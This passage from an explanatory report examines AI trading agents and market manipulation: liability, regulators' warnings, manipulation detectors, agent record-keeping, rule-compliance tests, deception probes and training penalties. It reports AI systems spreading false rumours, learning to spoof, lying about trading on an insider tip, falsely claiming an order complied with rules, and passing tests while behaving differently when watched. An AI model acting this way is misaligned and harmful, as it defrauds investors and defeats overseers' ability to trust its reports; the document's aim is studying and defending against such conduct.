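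In the United States, both the SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, have said that using AI does not reduce a firm's duties, according to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", as quoted in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*. That is a statement of policy, and a fraud case still requires proof of scienter.

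The developer is harder to hold liable. The SEC can pursue someone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to another person's violation, but if no person at the firm broke the law, there is no such violation. Prosecutors have struggled even when a human user clearly intended to manipulate the market. They charged Jitesh Thakkar, who had written software for the spoofer Navinder Sarao, but in 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other counts, and prosecutors dropped the case. A developer whose own tests showed an agent inventing rumours, and who sold it for trading without a warning, would be at greater legal risk. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability makes producers of defective software liable without fault, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate the people who bought the overpriced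 shares.

The broker carried out an ordinary sale of 10,000 shares and may never have seen the post. It must control the orders it sends to an exchange, and EU brokers must report suspicious trading, but neither duty makes the broker the author of a rumour. A broker's responsibility is less clear when it invites customers to connect outside agents. Finder reports that lawmakers worry brokers could avoid the usual investor protections by classing these agents as third-party tools. It is also unclear who the regulated adviser is when an autonomous agent gives "investment advice" in the legal sense. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), it could be the agent's developer, the platform that runs it or the firm that licenses it to customers, and the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow.

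### What officials have warned about and what they have seen

Most official warnings concern trading that destabilises a market, whether or not it involves a lie. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) gives the fullest such warning. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system. In his thought experiment, a neural network called Flo makes money by predicting other traders' orders. It learns that its best profits come in unstable markets, which gives it an incentive to make shocks worse, though nobody would notice this on a normal day.

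For example, a fund might have to sell 100,000 shares if the price falls below $9. Flo sells short at $9.10 and keeps selling until the price reaches $8.95. The fund's forced sales then push the price down to $8.50, and Flo buys the shares back. No one has made a false statement. Under American law, much would depend on whether Flo's trades had the purpose of inducing the fund to sell, and on whose purpose that was.

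The whole committee took up the idea in April 2025. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) said that trading models might learn that stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, and that collusion or other manipulation might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". These were predictions about more autonomous models, which did not yet appear to be in widespread use. Hall had likewise said he was describing a future risk, not something he saw in the market. He cited a Dutch survey in which trading firms relied mainly on simple statistical methods rather than neural networks.

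On 15 October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, meaning no threat to the financial system as a whole (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). An agent could cheat the buyers of one small company's shares without threatening the whole system, so his statement is not evidence that agents never mislead anyone.

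By the following summer, the Bank was less confident in the existing rules. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, told a conference on 30 June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) adds that a human is unlikely to be able to check every action, so firms may need better systems of accountability. A news report carried by Euronext called this a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), Breeden also compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, and said a human must be responsible for the models. But she reported that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

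Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he warned autonomous traders could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. The evidence on collusion comes largely from simulations such as those of Dou and colleagues, which Hall had cited in 2024.

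In its assessment that month, the Financial Policy Committee still found limited use of AI agents in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey of British financial firms, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so the share of firms with agents that trade autonomously could be smaller. The committee also said that liability and compensation remained unresolved for automated transactions that go wrong.

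In a letter dated 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee, and their colleagues asked the SEC to explain how its rules apply to AI trading agents. They wrote that agents in retail accounts raise serious questions about market integrity, brokers' responsibilities and developers' accountability. According to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), from Rep. Bill Foster's office, the letter also asks about the legal responsibilities of "AI agents themselves", although an agent has no money of its own to pay a fine with. The members requested answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai, a weak source, could find no public reply by 13 August.

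### Changing who pays

If intent is the wrong test for an agent, the smallest change is to base liability on recklessness or negligence by the people who deploy it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) favour objective standards of this kind in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Because an AI program does not have intentions as humans do, they would hold the people and companies who use it to a duty of reasonable care.

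Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the firm's agent posts a damaging falsehood, which would cost buyers $700,000. Tests that cost $20,000 would cut the chance to 2%. They would reduce expected losses by $56,000, so a firm that skipped them would be negligent. Courts would have to estimate such figures after the event, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before.

A recklessness standard is easier on firms that make honest mistakes, but it can reward ignorance. A firm that tests its agent and keeps the results creates evidence of what it knew, while one that never tests can say it had no warning, unless the danger was too obvious to miss. A negligence standard reduces this problem because failing to test can itself be careless.

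Strict liability would make the firm pay whether or not it had been careful. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that under a negligence rule, a careful firm ignores the harm that its precautions don't prevent. In the example, the remaining 2% chance costs buyers an expected $14,000 a year. If the ability to post earns the firm $25,000 a year, the firm keeps it under negligence and makes $5,000 after paying for testing. Under strict liability it would lose $9,000, so it would disconnect the social media account.

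But the $700,000 overstates the net loss. Much of it went to other people who innocently sold at the higher price, so a firm that had to repay all of it could take too few risks. It might also stop its agent from publishing accurate research, for fear of an error. Strict liability also works only if the liable party can pay, and most retail customers with a trading agent probably could not cover such a claim without insurance. Developers have more money and know more about their models, but they don't choose the owner's instructions or the other tools the owner connects.

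Duties to test and supervise apply before anyone has lost money. EU firms that trade by algorithm must have controls to ensure that their systems cannot be used to break the Market Abuse Regulation. In Britain, senior managers can be personally accountable. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* also describes principles for managing model risk that were issued to banks in 2023 and written partly with AI in mind. These principles do not cover many likely owners of trading agents, such as hedge funds and private customers.

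Hall would hold the trading manager responsible and have firms train their agents on the regulator's rule book. He thinks each firm would need to fit the rules to its own model and repeat the training so that the model does not forget them. The firm would also have to test whether the agent follows the rules for their own sake or only to avoid getting caught. This testing is the hardest part, because an agent that recognises the test can pass it and still break the rules later. These duties cost every firm money, including those whose agents would never have misled anyone, and large firms can afford them more easily.

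SEC Chairman Atkins wants to leave firms room to experiment and has said the SEC will not dictate which models they use. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he cited the late 1990s, when the SEC let new electronic trading systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of the heavier rules for exchanges. Those systems matched orders that customers had chosen to place. If an AI agent also chooses what to tell the public, its messages need to be supervised as well as its trades.

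## Monitoring and prevention

Regulators and exchanges search trades and public messages for patterns that suggest manipulation. The owner of an AI agent can also inspect its records and sometimes its internal workings. Owners and regulators can change the rules to make lying less profitable, which helps even when nobody detects the lie.

### Detectors that read forums and chats

The surveillance team at the German exchange Deutsche Börse compares trading with near real-time data on millions of social media posts, according to A-Team Insight. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports similar plans at the American futures regulator. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) describes agencies that use AI to monitor communication. Published research gives a better idea of how accurate such tools are than these reports do.

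In *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums*, Nam and Skillicorn (2023) tried to identify pump and dumps from the wording of posts about cheap shares in small companies. They collected 18,555 posts and 312,578 comments from two Reddit forums between October 2019 and June 2020. They had no list of proven cases, so they labelled a post as part of a pump and dump if the share's price and trading volume then rose far above their average for the previous five days and the price fell again. They left out the steepest rises because they assumed real news causes most of those.

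The best model tested, a neural network, caught 77% of the pump-and-dump posts and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. Only 53% of its alerts were right. Its overall accuracy was 85%, but a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 84%. The labels are also doubtful, because an honest tip is labelled as manipulation if the share happens to rise and fall, while a false tip that nobody believed is not. The model missed a post whose only claim was that a healthcare share was going "to the moon" and wrongly flagged one that described a share as "about to soar", though nobody could reliably tell the two apart by their wording.

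Manipulation is easier to detect when its organisers announce it. In *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) examined 283,017 messages from 39 public Telegram groups that organise crypto pumps and found 2,246 announcements of the coin to buy. They trained a simple program on the words and phrases in the earlier messages. The phrase "minutes left", for example, appeared near 41% of the announcements and near 2% of other messages. On later messages, the program caught 88% of the announcements, and 71% of its alerts were correct. It takes about 10 microseconds per message, so it can screen every message and pass the doubtful ones to a slower model or a person.

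In *The Doge of Wall Street*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2021) instead used trading data from about 900 crypto pumps. Their program looks for a sudden rush of orders to buy at any price and detects a pump within 25 seconds of its start, with few misses or false alarms. That may be fast enough for an exchange to step in, but it is late for members of the group, since prices in Li, Shin and Wang's sample began to fall after about 70 seconds. An agent that posts a false claim about a company leaves less evidence for either program to detect, because it does not need to announce a starting time.

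Language models can read trading records that don't fit a fixed pattern, but so far they are not very good at spotting manipulation in them. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed four recent models short extracts from simulated trading records and asked whether a marked trade was part of a manipulation. Half of the marked trades were. Kimi K3 caught 92% of the manipulative trades, but about 40% of its alerts were wrong. Claude Fable caught 75%, and a quarter of its alerts were wrong. Three of the four models did worst on pump and dumps. A simple statistical model caught 90%, and only a tenth of its alerts were wrong, but it had been trained on 900 examples from the same generator. The language models' scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when the researchers replaced account names that hinted at each trader's role, a clue that a real manipulator would not supply.

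Manipulators may adapt once they know what a detector looks for, so its accuracy can fall over time.

### Linking posts to positions

An author's posts and trades together are much better evidence of manipulation than either alone. Many people praise shares online or sell them, but far fewer buy a share, tell others that it is about to double, and sell it minutes later. A manipulator has to sell to make any money, but an honest investor who expected the price to double would have little reason to. The SEC built its case against the Atlas promoters by comparing the time of each tweet with the time of each sale.

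Using trading records to choose which posts to check makes a detector's flags much more reliable, because manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 post in 10,000 is part of a manipulation, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If an investigator runs it on every post, only about 1% of the flagged posts are manipulative. If the investigator runs it only on posts whose authors sold the share soon afterwards, and this group is a hundredth of the size but still includes every manipulator, about half of the flagged posts are manipulative.

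| | All posts | Posts whose author soon sold |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Manipulative posts | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 99 |
| Alerts that are right | 0.9% | 49% |

Both searches find the same 95 cases, but if each alert takes an hour to check, the first would take one person more than five years and the second about five weeks. In a real search, the detector might wrongly flag more than 1% of the honest people who sell soon after posting, because they probably look more suspicious than other honest people.

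By the same arithmetic, a larger share of a published detector's alerts would be wrong if manipulation were rarer than in the study's data. About half of the alerts from Nam and Skillicorn's detector were right because 16% of the posts in their data carried the pump-and-dump label. If only 1% had carried it and the error rates had stayed the same, about one alert in 18 would have been right. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), a study of insider trading on Polymarket, similarly recommends narrowing the search to the 11.3% of its data where inside information is relevant. If all the insider trading happens there, it is almost nine times as common there as in the data overall.

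Few organisations have records of both a person's trades and their posts. A broker knows who owns an account, but usually not what that person posts or under what name. Coalition Greenwich, writing about a congressional hearing at which Robinhood and Reddit testified, reports that most trading platforms lack the data to connect posts with people. Public data on orders are anonymous. Regulators can demand records from brokers and social media platforms, but they generally need a suspect first. AI agents could be easier to monitor than people, because the software that runs an agent carries out both its posts and its orders, and could record them in one log with exact times.

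Regulators can also act on the messages directly. ASIC's *Disrupting pump and dump activity on social media* describes how the Australian regulator posts messages on Telegram, from its own accounts, to people involved in blatant schemes. This costs little and may persuade some of them that they are more likely to be caught than they thought.

### Records of what an agent did

Ren and colleagues propose that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct any single decision from an agent's records without asking the agent. This requires recording the inputs and their times, the agent's stated reasons, the purpose of each order, the model's version and settings, and any human approval. No study in their survey recorded more than three of these five. Researchers most often kept the agent's own explanation, which is the least reliable part of the record.

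A reviewer may also want to rerun the decision that led to a false post, changing only the agent's financial position. The reviewer could take away the agent's shares or give it a short position, then see whether the falsehood disappears or reverses. Separating the effect of the position from chance would take many runs of each version, because models can vary even when nothing changes. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models gave repeatable results on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

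The survey lists ten kinds of record that a firm should keep, including messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory and statements from the broker. None of them covers what the agent publishes. This is a serious gap if the agent has a social media account, and the firm should store each post along with the trading position the agent held when it published the post.

The law is unclear about how much of this firms must keep. US brokers must store electronic records so that any change can be traced, but Ren and colleagues point out that the rule does not settle whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records. The model risk guidance that US regulators issued to banks in April 2026 excludes AI agents. Full records also cost money to store and protect, since they contain customers' data and a firm's trading ideas. A private customer with $1,700 in an agent account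 is unlikely to keep them, so in practice the broker or the developer would have to.

### Testing whether agents follow market rules

Luo and colleagues also tested the models as traders. Each trader started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. The rules varied by market, and one banned trades at more than 10% above or below the previous day's price. Software checked every order and blocked any that broke a rule or that the trader could not cover.

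The software blocked 9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders on average, 12% of Claude Fable's and 19% of Kimi K3's. Astra's figure is low partly because it placed no orders in more than 40% of its sessions. All three had more orders blocked when prompted to maximise profit than when given a neutral prompt. An older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, noted that a share's price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

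Some firms will ask one model to check another, and the checker's accuracy can depend on what it is given. Claude Fable approved 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it was given the rules, the account and the order. When it was also given the trader's explanation, it approved 19. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order reduced this to 2. The explanations had no clear effect on the other three models.

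These results are a good reason not to rely on rules in a prompt. In a further experiment in Ren and colleagues' survey, a trading agent accepted all 36 unauthorised actions that the researchers tried to get past it. Adding the rules to its prompt reduced this to 20. When separate software had to approve each trade, it blocked all the unauthorised actions and allowed the eight legitimate ones.

But a program can check an order against a price limit far more easily than it can check whether a post is true. The AI traders in Luo and colleagues' tests could not publish anything, and their orders did not move the price. The tests measure whether a model reads rules correctly and keeps track of its account, so an agent could pass all of them and still spread a rumour.

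### Detecting deception inside a model

A language model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that uses these numbers to estimate, for instance, whether the language model's reply is deceptive. The estimate does not depend on the language model's statements about itself.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on transcripts of a model concealing an insider trade, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 0.96 on tests of this kind, meaning they rate a random deceptive reply higher than a random honest one more than 96% of the time. It also cites follow-up work in which such probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. That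 could be a nuisance in finance, where an agent may have good reason to describe an imaginary market crash.

A score also depends on what counts as deception. Onyame and colleagues, who adapted the same team's grading method, label a report to the manager deceptive if it leaves out the tip, even if every sentence in it is true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets only statements that the model believes are false. Its best probes did better on long tasks than text-reading monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. But a probe for known falsehoods would miss an agent that misleads people by publicising only the favourable facts. It would also miss a reinforcement-learning trader that writes posts without understanding them.

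Running a probe takes little compute but requires access to the model's activations. Developers and anyone who runs an open model have that access, but a broker whose customers connect outside agents does not. The base-rate problem also applies to probes. If an agent seldom lies, most of a probe's alerts could be false even with a score of 0.96.

### Changing what a lie earns

All of these methods work mainly by raising q, the chance of getting caught, in the profit formula x(p(b) − p0) − c − qF. Liability rules set the penalty F and determine who pays it. Other measures reduce the gain, or what the agent counts as a gain.

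| Measure | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Subtracts a further penalty, h, from the agent's reward |
| Separating publishing from trading | Sets x to zero for the agent that publishes |
| Disclosing positions | Lowers p′(b), the effect of belief on price |
| Holding period | Replaces p(b) with a later price |
| Trading halt | Gives b time to correct before the agent can sell |

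Polymarket's Bitcoin contract is the best evidence that reducing the gain from manipulation can work. Suspected manipulators' profits almost vanished once the platform began settling bets on an average price, even though nobody had identified the manipulators.

### Penalties in training

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tried to train an AI trader not to manipulate the market. He first trained a detector on 2.6 million short sequences of simulated orders, about 3% of which came from a program written to spoof. He then put a reinforcement-learning trader in the same simulated market and rewarded it for profit, and it learned to spoof without being explicitly encouraged to.

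To discourage this, he cut the reward for each profitable trade according to the detector's score s, which runs from 0 to 1:

new reward = reward × (1 − s)

With a score of 0.75, a $100 profit counts as $25. In another version he left the reward unchanged and made the trader less likely to pick actions that would raise the score. The table gives daily averages. Its last column covers the simulated traders that a spoofer misleads, because they watch waiting orders for clues.

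| Trader | Detector score | Its profit | Result for order-watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fixed rules | 0.00 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | 0.00 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner, no penalty | 0.76 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner, reduced reward | 0.07 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner, discouraged actions | 0.04 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided traders stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason to doubt this. These traders earned about 40 to 50 times as much as the honest ones, and the order-watchers lost about 50 times as much. Some of that money may have come from misleading orders that the detector did not recognise, or from occasional spoofing that hardly affects the average score. Byrd warns that the method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises. The learner that could not cancel orders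 was much safer but earned very little.

Either way, the guidance cost the trader about two thirds of its profit. A firm that adopts it alone gives up that money to competitors, so regulators may need to require every firm to adopt it, which Byrd suggests they could do.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) adds fines to a small mathematical model of a spoofer. Once every manipulative action carries a large enough fine, only honest actions remain optimal. The fine is certain in that model, but the chance of paying one in a real market may be tiny. Training is one of the few places where a designer can bring the chance of a penalty close to 1, because the designer can examine everything the agent does. For statements, the nearest equivalent is the training by Abdulhai and colleagues, which penalised the agent when its listener held false beliefs. This requires a simulation in which the designer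 knows the truth.

### Separating publishing from trading

The simplest way to stop a trading agent from spreading rumours is to give it no means of posting. A firm that also wants to publish research can use a second agent for that. This separation works only if the publishing agent does not know the firm's positions, takes no instructions from the trading agent and earns no reward from trading profits. Byrd's 2025 experiment with social media posts used two programs, but the one that traded also chose the tone of the posts, so they were not really separate.

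Dividing the work between agents that still share a goal can increase misconduct. In Onyame and colleagues' insider-trading test, teams traded on the tip and lied about it twice as often as single agents.

Banning agents from both publishing research and trading on it would also end some honest research. The small short sellers whom Ljungqvist and Qian studied investigated companies because they could trade on what they found, and nobody paid them otherwise. The ban would remove their income along with the manipulators', and some shares would stay overpriced for longer. It therefore suits the agents of banks and brokers, which have other income, better than it suits independent researchers.

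### Disclosure, holding periods and halts

If an agent has to disclose that it owns 10,000 shares and plans to sell them this week, readers have a reason to discount its praise. In the earlier example, a false rumour that raised the price 70 cents produced a gain of $7,000. If disclosure halved the rise, it would halve the gain. But disclosure only works if readers notice it and care, and the investors who bought shares on the advice of anonymous spam did neither. Disclosure also makes readers discount true reports, and it lets a company see who profits from criticising it, which may lead the company to sue.

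Under a holding period, an author can't close a position for some time after publishing. Suppose the agent must wait 30 days, and there is a 90% chance that the truth will have come out by then and returned the price to $10. The expected gain from the rumour falls from $7,000 to $700. With a 5% chance of detection, a penalty of $14,000 is then enough to deter the agent, instead of $140,000. However, the rule also gives an agent that has spread a rumour a reason to attack anyone who corrects it during those 30 days.

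The delay also hurts honest short sellers. One might spend $6,000 investigating a company, sell 10,000 shares short at $11 and publish an accurate report that brings the price down to $10. If she can close her position at once, she makes $4,000 after costs. If she must wait 30 days, she pays the lender's fee for longer, and a takeover bid or a general rise in the market could wipe out her profit. If the added fee and risk together outweigh the $4,000 for her, she will not investigate. This would most affect traders with little money, who depend on publishing to bring the price down quickly. Exempting accurate reports would help, but somebody would have to decide which reports are accurate.

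A trading halt pauses trading for everyone so that a correction can reach investors before they sell. Nasdaq's halt during the Emulex hoax protected owners who would otherwise have sold near the bottom, but Jakob still profited because he had already closed his short position by then. A faster trigger would catch more hoaxes, but it would also stop trading after more true announcements, when owners may urgently want to sell and the price should move.

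Trading halts do little against a promoter who talks up a share over several weeks. Aldridge and colleagues argue for rules that target particular kinds of behaviour instead of a single volatility limit for everyone. In their simulation, agents that followed the crowd caused the most frequent periods of market stress, while the agent they call a manipulator caused the fewest but longest. This is weak support for the policy because the simulated trades had no effect on prices. *Project Logos*, from the Bank for International Settlements, may lead to direct tests. It is meant to observe language-model agents in a simulated market and explore ways to influence their behaviour.
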